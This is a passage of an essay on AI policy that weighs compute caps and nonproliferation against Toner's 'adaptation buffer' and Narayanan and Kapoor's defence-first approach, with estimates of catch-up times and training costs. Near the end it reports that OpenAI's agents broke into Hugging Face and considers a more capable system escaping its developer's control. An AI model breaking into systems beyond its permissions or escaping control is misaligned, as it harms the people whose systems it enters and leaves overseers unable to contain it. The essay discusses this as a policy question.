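A cap on computation that only careful countries obey would mostly help countries that ignore it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next country might take a couple of years. Their draft agreement would deny chips to countries that refused to join, then impose sanctions, and as a last resort allow members to disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Yudkowsky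 wrote more bluntly in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent up to a point. It has 191 members, and inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have built nuclear weapons. The world has so far survived those exceptions, whereas Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal. If they are right, enforcement has to be far more reliable than it has been for nuclear weapons. But threatening a nuclear power with an attack on its data centres could be the greatest risk in the plan if they are wrong about the danger.

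A member could also withdraw and start training immediately. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days, leaving other countries little time to object. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more, but people would lose all the useful services the chips provide. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips under inspection, with the option of limiting the production of new ones.

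### Using the head start to prepare

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, proposes a less drastic response in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She accepts that leading developers will reach a dangerous capability first and that it will later become cheap enough for almost anyone. She calls the period in between an adaptation buffer, and argues that governments and companies should use it to make society less vulnerable instead of trying to keep the capability scarce forever.

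The buffer might last about four years for a small developer who has to pay for a training run, but only about four months for one who can download a model with open weights.

A low cap could make this buffer much shorter. Without a cap, the richest companies reach a new capability while it is still expensive, which gives everyone else some warning. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may build it until better methods bring the computation it needs under that limit. A training run of that size would cost about $2 million at the price DeepSeek reported for V3, so many developers could follow almost at once. Scher and colleagues' system of approvals might hold most of them back. Without such a system, a cap would delay the capability but give people less time to react once it appears.

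Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also argue against nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect the necessary knowledge to spread too widely for governments to contain it. They also fear that if there were only a few tightly controlled models, people would neglect other defences and be badly exposed if one leaked. They propose protecting what attackers target instead. An email filter, for instance, works against a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. They add that companies can use AI to find weaknesses in their software before attackers do.

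This approach works well if defenders can install security fixes before the capability spreads. A company that updates its servers automatically may do this in days. Hospitals and power stations can take years because they depend on old equipment that they can't easily switch off, which leaves far more time for attacks like GLM-5.3's on Firefox. More advanced AI could help write the fixes, but somebody would still have to install them.

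Defence is slower still in biology. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine in December. That was extraordinarily fast, but still almost three times as long as open models have recently lagged behind the leading ones, and most of the world's population had to wait longer for a dose. Some defences can be ready beforehand, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring sewage for unfamiliar viruses. But if governments start only after a leading developer has demonstrated the danger, a buffer of a few months will often be too short. In such cases there is a good argument for lengthening it by withholding weights or limiting access to chips.

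Preparation also assumes that the first developer can control its own system. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone outside the company could have copied them. If a much more capable system escaped control in the same way, the harm would come from the leader's own system, and the time before others caught up would not help. Toner's proposal is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, with people in control throughout. People who share that expectation have little reason to want a compute cap. But anyone who thinks the first strong AI could be impossible to contain needs a way to stop the leaders, and preparing for imitators does not provide one.
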